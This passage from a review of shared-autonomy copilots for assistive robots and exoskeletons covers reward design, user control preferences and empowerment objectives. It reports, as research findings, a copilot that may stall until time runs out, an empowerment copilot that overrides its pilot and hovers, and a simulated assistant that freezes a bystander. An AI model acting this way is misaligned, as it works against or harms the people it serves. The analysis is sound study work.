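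None of the studies in the table followed people through months of ordinary use. The best evidence of over-reliance comes from the second drone-landing study, where people's last few assisted landings were less accurate than their earlier ones. People may have relied too much on the copilot, or they may have reasonably decided that a few centimetres did not matter on a platform half a metre wide. Most of the failures also came in those last landings, which suggests over-reliance, but there were too few failures for this to be strong evidence.

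The third drone-landing study comes closest to measuring performance after assistance ends, because ten participants returned a week later to fly alone. But they had never flown those missions alone beforehand, so we can't tell from their low success rate how the copilot had affected their skill. A second group that practised alone for the same time would have settled this.

Existing data from the 2018 lander study could show whether 30 assisted flights help or harm a player who then has to fly alone. Some participants flew with the copilot first and others flew alone first, so the two groups' unaided flights can be compared. With twelve players, the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

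Simulated students learned less from this copilot than from a method designed for teaching. This result is a reason to run a larger experiment with people, but it can't replace one, because the simulated students are surrogates too.

### Tests with disabled users

The cursor study's paralysed participant is the only person in the table with a disability that the device was meant to address. The 3.9-fold gain comes from a user for whom attempted leg movements, the first method tried, worked well enough. Trying more methods might have produced better signals for the two others with spinal cord injuries whose leg movements the decoder could not read well. Other EEG studies have used finger movements, standing up, thinking of words and mentally rotating a cube.

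*Robot Trajectron V2* is also meant for people who steer with a chin joystick or a neural implant. Its tests used people at a keyboard and monkeys with implants. Starting with these groups is sensible for a medical device, but neither has the fatigue, limited movement or years of experience with assistive devices that a disabled user may have. Experience can change what a person wants from assistance. The man with quadriplegia who tested three hand-written blending rules at home was faster with them but still preferred to steer without help.

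For exoskeletons, *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance* (Ou, Peng and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the intended users by altering healthy walking patterns to imitate the effects of a stroke. To simulate weakness, it multiplies a joint's movement by 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.4 a swing of 30 degrees becomes 18. Other formulas add stiffness or make joints move together when they should not. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of healthy and impaired walking patterns for training.

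The policy then chooses a weight β between 0 and 1 for each joint:

commanded angle = impaired angle + β × (healthy angle − impaired angle)

This is also policy blending, but the weight is learned and the method blends hip, knee and ankle angles instead of joystick input. If the impaired hip angle is 15 degrees and the healthy one is 25, a weight of 0.6 on the healthy angle gives 21 degrees. The researchers adapted the policy to patients by retraining only its last layers, which requires little data. When tested on recorded walking from 50 stroke survivors, the policy had an average squared error of 11.94, compared with 14.87 for a policy trained without the simulated patterns.

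Ou and colleagues describe their method as "simulation-to-real" and their result as an offline improvement. The real data are recordings of impaired walking, and no patient wore a device. A recorded leg follows the same path whatever the policy does, whereas a patient's leg might stiffen when a motor pulls on it, and the patient might lean away or stop. The study therefore narrows the gap in how impaired walking looks, but not in how patients respond to the device.

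In 2024, Hao Su, who led the work on that year's hip exoskeleton, said tests with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy were at an early stage, according to University of Michigan Robotics' *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*. Luo and colleagues expect that a controller for people with impaired gaits would need a small amount of data from each person and a different reward, which might account for the load on a joint or its range of motion.

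## What the reward asks for and what users want

The designer of a robot that works alone can reward an outcome, such as a cup standing on a particular shelf, but the designer of an assistant doesn't know which cup the user wants or where it should go. Users may also change their minds or choose a goal that nobody planned for. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter give the example of a driver who decides to pull into a parking space.

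Even if the designer knew the goal, they would not know how much help the user wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who must get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could carry the person to the other end. A reward for reaching the end of the hallway would be the same in both cases, but in the second the person does nothing.

### Four sources of reward

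The designers of the copilots and exoskeletons described so far chose among four main sources of reward, usually adding some general terms.

| What earns the reward | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's feedback | 2018 lander and quadrotor copilots | People have to judge many flights |
| Meeting general constraints | 2020 residual copilot | The copilot gains nothing when the user arrives |
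| Success at a simulated user's task | Drone-landing and assembly copilots, BRACE | The designer decides what counts as success |
| Reduced effort | Hip exoskeletons | Less effort may not be what the wearer wants |

Of these, only feedback could capture how much help a user wants. A user could mark a flight as a failure because the copilot had taken over, even if the vehicle landed in the right place, but the 2018 studies did not test this. Schaff and Walter object that asking for feedback after every flight may be taxing or infeasible.

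General constraints leave the choice of goal to the user, but they can produce copilots that are safe but never reach the goal. Rewarding success in simulation avoids this problem for tasks the designer anticipated. Rewarding reduced effort suits someone who wants to walk with less fatigue, but a person in rehabilitation may want to work harder.

### Should the copilot try?

In the assembly study, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, success earns 30, and failure or running out of time costs 50. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards at each step, trying is worth on average

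30p − 50(1 − p) = 80p − 50

A copilot that stalls until time runs out gets −50, so trying is better however small the chance of success. If stalling scored 0 instead, the copilot should try only when its chance of success, p, is above 62.5%, because only then is the expected reward of 80p − 50 positive. With a poor pilot, it might then do best to hold the part away from the hole until time ran out.

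The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether timeouts are penalized. Its table of rewards lists the penalty for "fail / timeout", but the caption mentions only dropping the object. The answer affects how to interpret the behavior of the copilot trained with the cloned pilot, which seemed to keep the gripper away from the hole whatever the pilot did. With such a poor pilot, that may have been the best policy if timeouts weren't penalized. If they carried a penalty of 50, it was a failure of learning, as Sha and colleagues believe.

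Discounting makes stalling more attractive even if timeouts carry a penalty of 50. The discount factor was 0.995 per step, so that penalty counts as only about 11 when it is 300 steps away. Stalling would then be better than an attempt that ends almost at once, unless the attempt had more than about a 49% chance of success.

The threshold also reflects how much risk is acceptable. If success earns S, failure loses F and stalling scores zero, the copilot should try when the probability of success, p, is above F/(S + F). With S = 30, someone assembling cheap plastic gears might set the penalty for a drop at 10, which gives a threshold of 25%. For a fragile part, they might set it at 270, which gives 90%. The trained copilot makes the same trade-off between success and failure for every user.

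The weights also set a penalty for help. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the size of the correction from the reward, so a correction of size 1 that lasts 300 steps subtracts 30, as much as a success adds. Some users would mind such a correction much more than others, but they can't change the penalty.

### Do people want more control or more success?

In *SAPS*, Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which some participants preferred keeping control to performing better. The study, *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), let 13 uninjured people and 4 people with spinal cord injuries each choose how much help to receive.

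They used a joystick to steer an assistive robot arm. The program used policy blending with a confidence curve, as Dragan and Srinivasa had done. Three numbers set the curve's shape: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it stopped increasing, and the largest weight allowed.

After a practice task, participants did two more tasks. In one they reached for a mug or a box, and in the other they put a spoon into one of two bowls. Before each task, they tried steering alone and with three preset levels of help. They could then ask for changes such as "more" or "little less", and an experimenter adjusted the curve until they were satisfied. This took ten minutes on average. Finally, they made three recorded attempts each with the minimum, the maximum and their own setting.

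The 17 participants each chose a setting for two tasks, making 34 settings in all. Seven of these were slower than the maximum help by at least one standard error, and 14 required more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not simply minimizing time or effort. But the count of slower settings is weak evidence, because with three attempts per level, chance alone would produce roughly five to eight even if the chosen and maximum levels were equally fast.

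The changes people made between tasks are more convincing. Uninjured participants reduced the help for their second task, but then took longer and switched modes more often. Participants with spinal cord injuries increased the help and became faster. So the clearest preference for control came from the people who needed the help least. Four injured participants are too few to show what people with such injuries generally want.

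*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) also found that more robot autonomy improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency, the feeling that they control what happens. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* notes that most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level of autonomy, so they can't show this trade-off.

But people who want control may still want help with steering. According to *SARI* (2022), disabled adults who operate assistive robots have said in surveys that they prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 13 able-bodied people ranked the methods they had used on a real robot arm, and none put steering alone first. Six chose the takeover rule, which gave them full control whenever they moved the stick and also had the highest success rate.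 The man with quadriplegia in the same study, however, preferred steering alone.

Ratings of control can also be a poor guide to performance. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had three groups of ten people use robot arms to move blocks and test tubes. One group worked alone, one received help based on the geometry of the task, and one received help when a program detected frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness for at least a second. The program used the person's pulse, their arm movements and video of their face.

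| Measure | No help | Help based on geometry | Help based on emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of overall control, from 0 to 10 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Average share of the hardest task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

The group with emotion-based help felt most in control but completed the least of the hardest task. They were also slightly less satisfied than the group with geometry-based help. Each group had ten different people, so these differences could be due to chance. The program's estimate of a person's state matched that person's own description only 25.9% of the time, so it is unclear how much detecting emotions contributed.

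### Penalizing interventions

The simplest way to protect a user's control is to penalize the copilot for intervening, as the residual copilots and Tan and colleagues' intervention budgets do. This requires no model of the user's goal. But to set the penalty, the designer has to guess how much the user minds being corrected, and the groups in the 2016 study changed their settings in opposite directions. Gopinath and colleagues add that the right amount of help can change as a disease progresses or rehabilitation succeeds.

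They also doubt that a formula can capture everything a user cares about, such as fatigue and satisfaction, so they let people adjust the help themselves. A learned copilot could offer a similar choice if the designer trained it with many penalties and gave the network the penalty as an extra input, which each user could then set. Users would need time to try several settings, and they would have to try them again when their needs changed.

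### Keeping the user's options open

Du and colleagues propose rewarding the copilot for the user's empowerment, which measures how much the user's actions can affect what happens. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. I is the mutual information between them:

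I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. With base 2, someone who can't leave their square has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and someone who can reach eight squares has 3 bits. Opening a door that is too small for the person doesn't increase their empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to a room they can already enter.

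Du and colleagues add this quantity to the general reward:

R = R_general + c · E(s)

where c sets its importance. They first tested the idea with a simulated person surrounded by blocks that only a helper could move. One version of the helper inferred the person's goal, and another maximized empowerment without considering goals. They ran 100 trials of each.

| Helper | Success, starting in a corner | Success, starting in the centre |
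|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 50% |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 100% |

When the list of goals was short and correct, inferring the goal worked better because it was faster. From the centre, the simulated person needed 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment helper. But when the list was wrong or very long, the goal-inferring helper sometimes put a block on the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence. A real person would probably show that the block was in the way, so these failures may overstate the problem.

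Computing empowerment takes too long for a copilot that learns while people play, so for Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of the final positions as a rough substitute. Their copilot, based on the 2018 method, already earned a reward for landing at the right site, and they added this variance to that reward.

Twenty people flew 50 times with this copilot and 50 times with one trained without the extra term. Their success rate was 33% with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher for control, 4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

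When c was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Empowerment encourages this because a lander can reach many more places from the air than from the ground. Many goals, like landing, leave the user with fewer options once reached. If a landing earned 100 and hovering earned 0.2 per step, hovering for 1,000 steps would earn 200, ignoring discounting.

### Counting only what the user actually does

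Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, base their measure on the user's actual behaviour instead of the most informative actions the user could take. They call it effective empowerment:

E = expected sum over t of βᵗ · I(uₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Here uₜ is the user's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, S⁺ is the state at a random later time, and β is the discount factor. The mutual information I is the average of

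log [P(S⁺ | s, u) / P(S⁺ | s)]

Suppose a user steers left half of the time and right half of the time, and each choice leads to a different room. Once the user steers left, the probability of the left room rises from 0.5 to 1, so the action provides log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information about the room. If a copilot takes the user to the same room either way, the action provides 0 bits. This reward therefore discourages the copilot from ignoring the user.

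To estimate the ratio, Myers and colleagues train networks to distinguish the states that followed an action from other states. The method requires observing the user's actions, which can be difficult in general but is easy in shared autonomy because the user sends commands.

They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. In place of a human player, they used a network trained to imitate people from recordings. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

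| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. But the helper that acted at random roughly matched or beat the two older methods, so outperforming them is weak evidence that effective empowerment works well. The tests included no people.

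Myers and colleagues prove that, over a sufficiently long horizon,

√E ≤ (k/e) · J

where J is the user's average reward, k measures how consistently the user pursues that reward, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that users' goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals are much more concentrated, since a pilot who wants to land has little use for the ability to reach every point in the sky.

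Empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, having a child leaves a family with far fewer options for where to go on vacation, but an assistant should not try to prevent them from having one.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Wheelchairs and robot arms often share a space with people they aren't helping. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulated grid of five by five squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant. They measured how much the trained assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment, compared with an assistant that acted at random:

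D = bystander's empowerment with the random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

A positive D means that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each of two types of assistant, one that maximized the user's empowerment and one that inferred the user's goal.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
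|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that inferred the goal did at least as much harm as those that used empowerment, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable types of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them.

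Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not help the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident, rather than no assistant.

In 106 layouts where maximizing the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, maximizing their combined empowerment increased the bystander's in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But it significantly reduced the user's reward. The combined objective also weighted the two people equally, and there is no obvious way to choose the weights for a device that belongs to one of them.

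### Staying uncertain about the goal

An assistance game keeps the user's goal in the reward without requiring the designer to know it. The person and the machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it from the person's behaviour. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under different names. The paper also describes the hidden-goal method of Javdani and colleagues as a small example of an assistance game.

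In such a game, yielding can earn the machine more reward even without a penalty for intervening. Suppose reaching for the right cup earns 1 and reaching for the wrong one loses 1. If the machine's guess has a 60% chance of being right, acting now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If waiting for one more command reveals the goal but loses 0.1, waiting earns 0.9. The machine should wait unless its guess has more than a 95% chance of being right.

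As Du and colleagues point out, this still requires a good model of the user and a set of candidates that includes the true goal. *AssistanceZero* addresses the second requirement by allowing a very large number of goals. Most earlier work used about ten reward parameters or fewer, but *AssistanceZero*'s environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, as many as about 1,330 independent yes-or-no choices would give. The machine can't consider that many goals one at a time, the way the method with two cups does.

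An assistance game could also treat the desired amount of help as part of the hidden reward, but the same command can then have two explanations. A user who pushes against the copilot may want the other cup, in which case the copilot should help the user reach it, or may want to reach the same cup without help, in which case the copilot should stop helping.

Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. In their grid, the helper that put a block on the true goal could have switched to maximizing empowerment once the person stopped moving. It would then have moved the block away, even without knowing that the person wanted to go there.
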